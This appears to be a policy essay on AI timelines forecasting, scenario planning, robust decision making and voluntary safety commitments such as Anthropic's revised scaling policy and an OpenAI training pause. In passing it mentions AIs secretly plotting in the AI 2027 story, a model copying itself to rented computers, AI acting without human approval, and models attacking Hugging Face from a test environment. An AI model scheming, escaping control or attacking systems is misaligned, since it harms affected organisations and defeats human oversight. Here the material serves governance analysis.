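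The dates then moved earlier again. The reasons given in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) included faster growth in the length of programming tasks that AI could complete, and how impressive Kokotajlo found Claude Opus 4.6. By August, the group had also started to use AI companies' revenue and how much AI sped up programmers in its forecasts, because it thought task length alone had "huge weaknesses" (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). One weakness is that nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace every programmer.

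### How *AI 2027* had held up by late 2026

In February 2026, the authors graded the first nine months of the story and found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted. Their July estimate of 75% was preliminary. In the story, AI scored 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, rather than in June as in the story. Its yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the story's $18 billion.

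The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on track, including the predictions that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable and that many companies would find uses for them anyway. Some of the predictions were easy; the authors admit that their account of how companies write rules for their models was already true when they published it. Checks by other people also help, and *ai 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* describes an independent project that lists evidence for and against each prediction.

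Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the authors' models before publication and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive. The scenario seemed far-fetched to them at the time, but a year later they found many of its specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

In November 2026 the testing organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, if so, AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the story on this measure. Less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down, and gave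 a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

That conclusion depends heavily on one uncertain estimate, since METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) also cautions that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, and that AI that excels at research may still lack the data it needs to master other kinds of work. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration.

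*AI 2027* was right that AI would start to speed up its own development, though many test scores rose later than it predicted. Its most frightening events, such as the theft of OpenBrain's model and the AIs' secret plotting, happen in 2027 or later, so nobody can check them yet. One sceptic, Jan Kulveit, has bet that *AI 2027* will prove less accurate than a story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kulveit will pay $800 if *AI 2027* proves at least as accurate by April 2028, and win $100 if it doesn't.

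### Acting out an AI race

The writer of a scenario has to decide what everyone in it does. In a role-playing exercise, different people make those decisions, and they may surprise the organisers.

One of the best-documented AI exercises is *Intelligence Rising*, which Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox described in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020). They designed it partly to train AI developers and policy professionals, and by then had tested it at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. Teams play leading AI companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. In each round, they decide what to research and which policies to adopt, and they can negotiate or compete with one another. Facilitators then tell them the results.

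*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by the same designers and Alexander Saeri, reports what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races between teams made the game world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last. Security mattered more than one would expect from a list of research decisions, because a team could lose its advantage if another stole its work. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

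These are useful warnings for anyone drafting a treaty, but they do not measure how governments would behave. The designers chose the rules, including how quickly AI could advance and how dangerous it could become. Players also risk nothing by signing a bad agreement or starting a war.

There is better evidence that role-playing helps people predict decisions in ordinary conflicts. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), Kesten Green disguised six real conflicts, such as a hostile takeover and a dispute over water, and asked people to choose the outcome from a short list. People using their own judgement were right 28% of the time, about the same as guessing. Game theorists were right 37% of the time, and groups who acted out the conflict were right 64% of the time. So an exercise might help a government predict how rivals will react to a pause in AI development, but not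 how soon AI will be able to do AI research, because the organisers have to supply that timing themselves.

### Vivid detail and false confidence

Adding detail to a story can only make it less likely, but often makes it more believable. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second group's was 0.47%, although the second event cannot happen without the first. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

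Experts who consider several scenarios can make the related mistake of overestimating their probabilities. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reports that when he asked specialists to think through detailed futures for Canada and Japan, they gave the outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. The open-minded experts, who usually made the best forecasts, inflated their estimates the most, because they could see how almost any story might come true.

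A detailed story is unlikely to be right in every part, which is a good reason not to treat *AI 2027* as a prediction of exactly what will happen. If a story depends on ten claims, and each has an 80% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the whole story has only an 11% chance of being right (0.8¹⁰). Lifland recalls giving a 10% or 20% chance to the goals that the AIs develop in the story. But AIs could take control in many different ways, so that outcome can be much more likely than any one story that leads to it.

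Detail also made it possible to grade the story and discover that OpenBrain's lead was too large. A reader can keep these advantages by estimating the probability of the general outcome before reading the story, then asking which facts in the story justify changing that estimate. If the story has only made the outcome easier to picture, the estimate should not change.

### Assumptions that no scenario in the set changes

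People who compare several futures may not notice what they all have in common. Both endings of *AI 2027* follow the same path until the committee votes, so both include extremely rapid progress and misaligned AI. A reader who compares them learns nothing about a world where progress stalls. Huang also found it bleak, and too neat, that the fate of humanity depended on whether the committee voted 6–4 or 4–6.

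The UK set covers a wider range, but its six uncertainties, with five possible scores each, allow 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, and the office described only five of them. The office acknowledges that it generally assumed more capable AI would lead to wider use, although laws or public distrust could prevent this. An official who relied on the set might neglect a future in which AI is highly capable but few people are allowed to use it.

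More scenarios would help only up to a point, since busy officials will not read fifty. It may be more useful to have critics write one of the five, or to publish the rejected scenarios with the reasons for rejecting them. The AI Futures Project offered prizes for rival scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

### When readers supply the missing probabilities

If a government publishes five futures without probabilities, some readers will treat each as having a 20% chance. Others will plan for the one in the middle or the one that worries them most. Climate researchers, for example, created a scenario called RCP8.5 to explore a future with very high emissions and did not give it a probability. Many studies and news reports still called it "business as usual", as if it were the expected result of doing nothing. In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and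 Glen Peters argued that this was misleading, because such high emissions had become increasingly implausible.

Probabilities can mislead people too. An official estimate that the Take-Off scenario has a 10% chance of happening would attract headlines, and departments might ignore that scenario in favour of the most likely one. Experts disagree so much about AI that the figure would depend mainly on which experts the government asked.

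The UK office could avoid some of this difficulty by giving probabilities for separate events instead of whole stories. In its scenarios, AI progress either slows, continues at its current pace, or accelerates. If the boundaries between these were clear, exactly one would happen by 2030, so experts' probabilities would add up to 100%. Publishing the full range of the experts' answers would also show departments how little the experts agree.

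*AI 2027* has the opposite problem, because its title contains a year. Lifland thinks this is partly why many readers focused on 2027 and were annoyed to learn that it was not the authors' median forecast. He still believes the story moved many people in the right direction by persuading them that AGI could arrive soon.

### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Experiments show that scenarios can change how people think. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013) that management students who did a scenario exercise were less influenced by the wording of a choice. They also rated their own decisions more highly, which is weak evidence that the decisions were better. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied transport experts judging real long-term investments. After using several scenarios, the experts tended to prefer investments they could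 adapt later. That is sensible if the future is very uncertain, but the researchers could not check which investments paid off, because that would take decades.

Studies of companies can measure their results but cannot easily establish what caused them. René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum (2018) assessed how well prepared for the future large companies were in 2008 and examined their results in 2015. The best-prepared companies were 33% more profitable than the average. But good management may explain both the preparation and the profits, and scenarios were only one part of what the researchers assessed.

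Governments do not always act on what they learn from an exercise. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which tested Britain's response to an imaginary flu pandemic and revealed serious gaps, including in social care. By June 2020, the government had completed only 8 of the exercise's 22 recommendations. The official inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that Britain had also prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its planning concentrated on influenza. Officials were so used to that scenario that they paid too little attention to others.

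There is even less evidence that AI scenarios improve people's understanding or decisions. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have widely used its 2023 scenarios, which shows that officials want such material but not that it improved any policy. Lifland thinks people who entered AI safety because of *AI 2027* may understand the danger more clearly than other newcomers, but nobody has tested this. The Citrini scenario, a story about an economic crisis, may have moved share prices for a day, but that would not show that people made better choices.

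Researchers could run a fairer test at modest cost. They could give similar teams of officials the same AI policy problem and randomly assign some of them to use scenarios. Experts could then judge the plans without knowing which teams had used scenarios. The experts could also introduce an event that none of the scenarios contained and see whose plans worked best in response.

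## Choosing policies when probabilities are disputed

Governments usually rank risks by how likely they are and how much harm they would do, then prepare for the ones at the top. For AI, the ranking depends heavily on which experts a government asks. Officials could wait for the experts to agree, but they may not do so until the danger has arrived or passed. Or officials could look for a policy that would work tolerably well whichever experts are right.

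### Testing plans instead of predicting

Researchers at RAND developed a method for this, called *robust decision making*. It grew partly out of an argument about military computer models. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, Britain sent a fleet. RAND researchers who distrusted their colleagues' combat simulations challenged them to predict the war before the fleet arrived. The modellers declined because they had built the simulations for insight rather than prediction. The sceptics wondered how useful insight could be from a model that nobody trusted to predict anything.

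A model can show when a plan would fail even if the probabilities are disputed. Nobody knew how well Argentina's anti-ship missiles would work in the Falklands War, and they proved unexpectedly effective. But a planner could simulate both weak and strong missiles in advance and check whether the British fleet had enough protection in each case.

Robust decision making starts with one or more proposed policies. Analysts test each policy in many possible futures and work out what the futures where it fails have in common. They then revise the policy and test it again. The revised policy often names observable events, called triggers, that will start a review or an action. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) uses the method to look for a mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. People who disagree about the future climate may still accept the same mix.

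Suppose a government plans to license only companies with very large data centres. The plan fails if a small company can train a dangerous model cheaply. The government could instead require a licence for any model with certain abilities, or it could monitor the cost of training and review the rule if that cost falls below an agreed level. It can make either change without estimating how likely cheap training is.

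### Three policies in three futures

The table gives invented losses for three policies in three futures. Each loss includes the cost of the policy and the harm that AI does. Modest preparation might mean hiring experts, inspecting companies and rehearsing emergencies.

| Policy | Slow progress | Steady progress | Take-off | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| Modest preparation | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
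| Strict limits | 8 | 5 | 4 | 8 |

A policy's *regret* is its loss minus the loss of the best policy for the future that actually happens. In a take-off, strict limits are best, with a loss of 4. Waiting has a loss of 20, so its regret is 16. Modest preparation has the smallest maximum regret, which is 4.

Planning only for the most likely future can give a much worse result than weighing all the possibilities. If slow progress has a 50% chance, steady progress 20% and take-off 30%, a government that plans only for slow progress will wait. Waiting has an average loss of 6.8, compared with 3.8 for modest preparation.

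Now suppose only slow progress and take-off are possible, and take-off has probability p. The average losses are 20p for waiting, 2 + 6p for preparation and 8 − 4p for strict limits. Preparation is best if p is between 1/7 (about 14%) and 60%. Two advisers who put take-off at 20% and 55% disagree a great deal about AI, but both should recommend preparation, so the government need not wait for them to settle their dispute.

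Preparation can also be a reasonable compromise between people whose probabilities fall outside that range, because each expects to lose much less by accepting it than by accepting the other's preferred policy. Someone who puts the probability of take-off at 5% prefers waiting, and expects the loss to be 1.3 higher with preparation and 6.8 higher with strict limits. Someone who puts it at 80% prefers strict limits, and expects the loss to be 2 higher with preparation and 11.2 higher with waiting.

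Preparation still does badly in a take-off, so the government might add a trigger for strict limits. Suppose monitoring adds 0.5 to the loss in every future, but detecting a take-off in time lets the government impose limits that reduce the loss there from 8 to 5. With a timely warning, the total losses are then 2.5, 2.5 and 5.5, and the maximum regret falls from 4 to 2.5. If the warning comes too late, the government loses 8.5 instead of the 8 it would have lost without monitoring. With a 30% chance of take-off, monitoring reduces the expected loss only if it gives a timely warning in at least 56% of take-offs.

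*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the regret criterion to a mathematical model of AI development. It considers 13 versions of the technology, which differ, for example, in how productive safety research is and whether its results carry over to stronger models. It selects the commitment whose probability of catastrophe is never far above the lowest a regulator could achieve if it knew which version was true.

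### What a government would need to be able to do

Officials can also start from the actions a crisis might require. If a model copied itself to rented computers, for example, somebody would have to notice, and one agency would have to take charge and have the legal power to order the computers shut down. A government can check whether it has these abilities without knowing how likely such an escape is.

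In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) report a pilot study of this approach that they ran in August 2026. They point out that Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year. They instead collected scenarios for four kinds of crisis, using three either-or questions for each kind.

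| Crisis | Questions that distinguish the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Do few or many people have access to the AI? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does anybody intend the outcome? Does the user have authority to use the AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| Biological harm | Does anybody intend it? Does the user have authority? Do few or many people have access? |
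| Cyberattack | Does anybody intend it? Do few or many people have access? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three questions give eight combinations for each kind of crisis. The researchers wanted the scenarios to be as varied as possible, because plans based on a lopsided set would give too much weight to the threats it overrepresents. An American planning exercise once used 15 national scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, so a capability that was useful only against terrorists would have looked useful in 80% of them.

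For each capability in each scenario, the team asked whether it would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rated its effectiveness and harmful side effects on three-point scales.

A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. The broadest rule, "no-regret", counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least partly without severe side effects. It does not calculate regret as in the example above. A stricter rule counts only the scenarios in which the capability changes the course of the crisis. Other rules require that the capability does not harm outsiders, that it is irreplaceable, or that it is irreplaceable in a scenario that threatens human existence.

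Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries are useful in most crises, and both ranked near the top under most of these rules. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive actions, because coordination seldom ends a crisis by itself. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while cutting off the use of a dangerous model qualified in 32%, more than any other action.

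The team also found that governments would have the most trouble improvising a response to a loss of control. In 62% of the combinations they assessed for that crisis, a government would need a capability it could not put together in time. The figure was lower for cyberattacks, at 36%, because governments already have institutions that deal with them.

These results are very preliminary. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves instead of asking a large panel of experts. The ratings for capabilities that no government has tried are informed guesses. The method also doesn't specify when to act. But if a larger study produces a similar ranking, governments could begin by naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis, which costs little and doesn't require agreement about probabilities.

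### RAND's advice on adaptive plans

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts to choose which futures to prepare for, as defence planners do with a possible war over Taiwan, instead of building a plan around one date. They want plans to change as evidence arrives, with reassessment triggered by events such as AI completing multi-week software projects by itself or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

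Different policies need different evidence. Security measures should take effect when a model first shows a dangerous ability, because waiting until the model is on sale may be too late. Support for research and training should continue regardless of the latest forecast, since stopping and starting is expensive. Help for workers can wait until jobs disappear only if governments have already set up the benefit and retraining systems, which can take years to build.

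Sarma and colleagues do not want triggers to set off policy responses automatically. AI has passed professional exams and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but no single one changed policy dramatically. People found it hard to specify the right thresholds in advance and then argued about what crossing them meant.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's reports that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026, but completed only 26% of its research and development work with just high-level human supervision in August. A policy set to begin when AI has automated 50% of the company's work would have begun under the first measure but not the second. Such a trigger is of little use unless people agree beforehand what to count.

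A trigger that only starts a review is easier to agree on, because a false alarm does little harm. But officials can review the evidence and then do nothing. A government could reduce that risk by deciding in advance who must respond, by what date, and what will happen if they don't decide.

Sarma and colleagues warn that too little preparation could leave dangerous models without safeguards, while premature rules could favour large companies, hinder the use of AI for defence, and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. The possibility of catastrophe could justify almost any spending if nobody weighed it against these drawbacks. They therefore favour investments that would be useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise and the ability to test models, but concede that many of these would not be ready in time if AGI arrived within a few years.

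### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies have tried a stricter kind of trigger called an *if-then commitment*, a promise to take particular precautions if a model reaches a particular level of ability. The company doesn't have to predict when the model will reach that level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a company that promises tighter security and monitoring if its model could meaningfully help novices make and use weapons of mass destruction.

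Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023 and that 11 other companies followed. The policy led Anthropic to introduce stronger safeguards in May 2025 to stop people from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The original policy also implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep the risk acceptably low, but the company dropped that commitment in February 2026.

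Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

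The company's other main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

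Under the new policy, Anthropic will still delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the model is safe, or if all its leading competitors have strong protections that it has not yet matched. Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, when a pause would hurt Anthropic most and perhaps be most valuable to everyone else.

Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than many people thought. Since its second version, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protections. It also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that would require expensive precautions or a pause. Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first, but decided that an honest policy was better than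 a promise the company would not keep. They also welcomed the company's new public risk reports, though Anthropic still largely assesses itself, and other companies may weaken their promises without publishing more.

The threshold for automating AI research shows both the ambiguity and the incentive. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully replace an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one, at which AI would compress two years of progress into one. A company that sets the threshold, runs the test and bears the consequences will always face the suspicion that it raised the threshold to avoid crossing it, though the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic did so.

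Readers then noticed that the new threshold could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace of progress. METR's November estimate of AI's effect on progress at Anthropic was too uncertain to show whether AI had already doubled the pace.

Regulators could help by setting common thresholds and having independent evaluators run the tests. But as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out, no institution can force a frontier company to delay or withdraw a model under voluntary commitments.

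### When a trigger did stop work

OpenAI responded more firmly in August 2026 to the possibility that a model would cross a risk threshold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", a threshold for hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards. It took these steps before it was sure that Astra had crossed the threshold.

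OpenAI cites both the threshold and its models' attack on Hugging Face in July as reasons for slowing down. A real break-in may have persuaded managers more than a test result alone would have. The slowdown was also limited. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023.

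OpenAI also introduced an emergency trigger. If its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule makes stopping the default when the evidence is unclear. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed more broadly that a company should have to set out structured evidence about the safety of any frontier training run that uses rewards before continuing it. An ordinary if-then commitment lets work continue until somebody shows that the model is dangerous, whereas this proposal would stop work unless somebody can show that it is safe enough. Inconclusive tests would then delay training instead of precautions, though somebody must still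 decide how much evidence is enough.

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) suggests borrowing from bank regulation, which requires banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. Precautions for an AI model would increase gradually with its computing power, its autonomy and the number of systems it can affect, so developers would gain less by keeping a model just below a threshold. Controls could still be tightened at once after alarming test results. Mehta multiplies the three factors together, so a powerful model in a sealed test environment would score almost zero. He therefore adds a minimum score for such models, which is sensible because the attack on Hugging Face began in a supposedly secure test environment.

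### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that affects all of these plans, now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. When a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and daily life depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission early in the twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

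Collingridge recommended choices that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong, rather than banning new technologies or trying harder to predict their effects. For AI, that could mean keeping a way to run hospitals or power stations without it, or giving a new law an expiry date. Releasing a model for download is much harder to reverse than running it on the company's own computers, because the company cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded.

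Fast progress makes the dilemma worse, because it shortens the time between learning about a danger and losing the chance to prevent it. Chan and colleagues consider what could happen after AI takes over all AI research. If recent estimates of the returns to research still held and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. If a law then took a year to pass, the models it was written for would be out of date by ten years of progress at today's pace.

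Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures now and activate them as evidence emerges. They suggest that companies should report how much of their research AI does and how quickly their algorithms improve. A legislature could also pass emergency powers in advance, with a clear trigger and a time limit. This would save time later, but legislators would have to decide how much power to grant before knowing what the emergency will be.

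### Why probabilities still help

A government that refuses to discuss probabilities can make serious mistakes. In the earlier example with two futures, minimising maximum regret means choosing modest preparation whatever the chance of take-off. But if that chance were only 1%, preparation would have an average loss of 2.06, about ten times the 0.2 for waiting.

People also use probabilities when they choose which futures to test. Planners leave an alien invasion out of AI plans because it seems too unlikely. A planner who leaves it out but includes take-off has made a rough estimate of how likely each one is. If the planner states these estimates, other people can challenge them.

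A rough estimate is often enough. In the example, officials don't need to know whether the chance of take-off is 25% or 40%, only whether it is likely to be between 14% and 60%. They can ask experts that question directly, and spend more on research if many of the answers fall near either boundary, where a better forecast could change the decision.

Probabilities can also help officials compare precautions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which divide a danger into linked events and give each a probability that depends on the others. Suppose a cyberattack succeeds only if the attacker finds a flaw and then gets past the defenders. A safeguard that cuts the chance of finding a flaw from 50% to 10% would reduce the overall risk by four-fifths, if nothing else changes. People who dispute the overall risk may find that they disagree about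 only one step.

Robust decision making can use probabilities. Analysts can test a policy with several sets of probabilities, including those of its strongest critics, and report which sets would make another policy better. Conditional forecasts are especially useful for this.

### Value judgements in a "robust" choice

Critics can object that calling a policy "robust" makes the judgment sound like a technical finding when it depends on what people care about. In the example, strict limits in a slow future have a loss of 8, which might include the deaths of patients waiting for a medicine that AI would have helped to discover. A take-off might harm people worldwide, including some who are not yet born. No computer model can determine how to weigh these losses.

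The choice of policy can depend on how much weight is given to losses in a take-off. If these losses counted more than twice as much as in the table, strict limits would have the lowest maximum regret. If they counted ten times as much, preparation would be best only for take-off probabilities between about 2% and 13%. Two ministers who both put the chance at 30% could therefore choose different policies because they weight the losses differently, and better forecasting would not resolve their disagreement.

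Another weakness of the regret rule is that an option nobody would choose can affect the result, so whoever draws up the list of options can influence the choice. Suppose somebody proposes an emergency programme that would lose 12 in the slow future, 10 in the steady one and nothing in a take-off. The government would reject it because its maximum regret is 12. But adding it to the list raises the maximum regret of modest preparation from 4 to 8, the same as for strict limits, because modest preparation is now compared with an option that loses nothing in a take-off.

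Mengesha and colleagues admit that leaving scenarios unweighted is "a stance and not neutrality". If seven scenarios in a set threaten human existence and twenty do not, the counts act as hidden weights. Adding explicit weights would bring back the dispute about probabilities that the researchers wanted to avoid.

The objection applies to ordinary forecasting too, since anyone who calculates an average loss must also decide how bad each outcome is. Analysts can make these judgements easier to see by publishing the losses they assumed, who would bear them, and how much the numbers would have to change for another policy to be best. Voters and their representatives could then argue about the losses as well as the probabilities.
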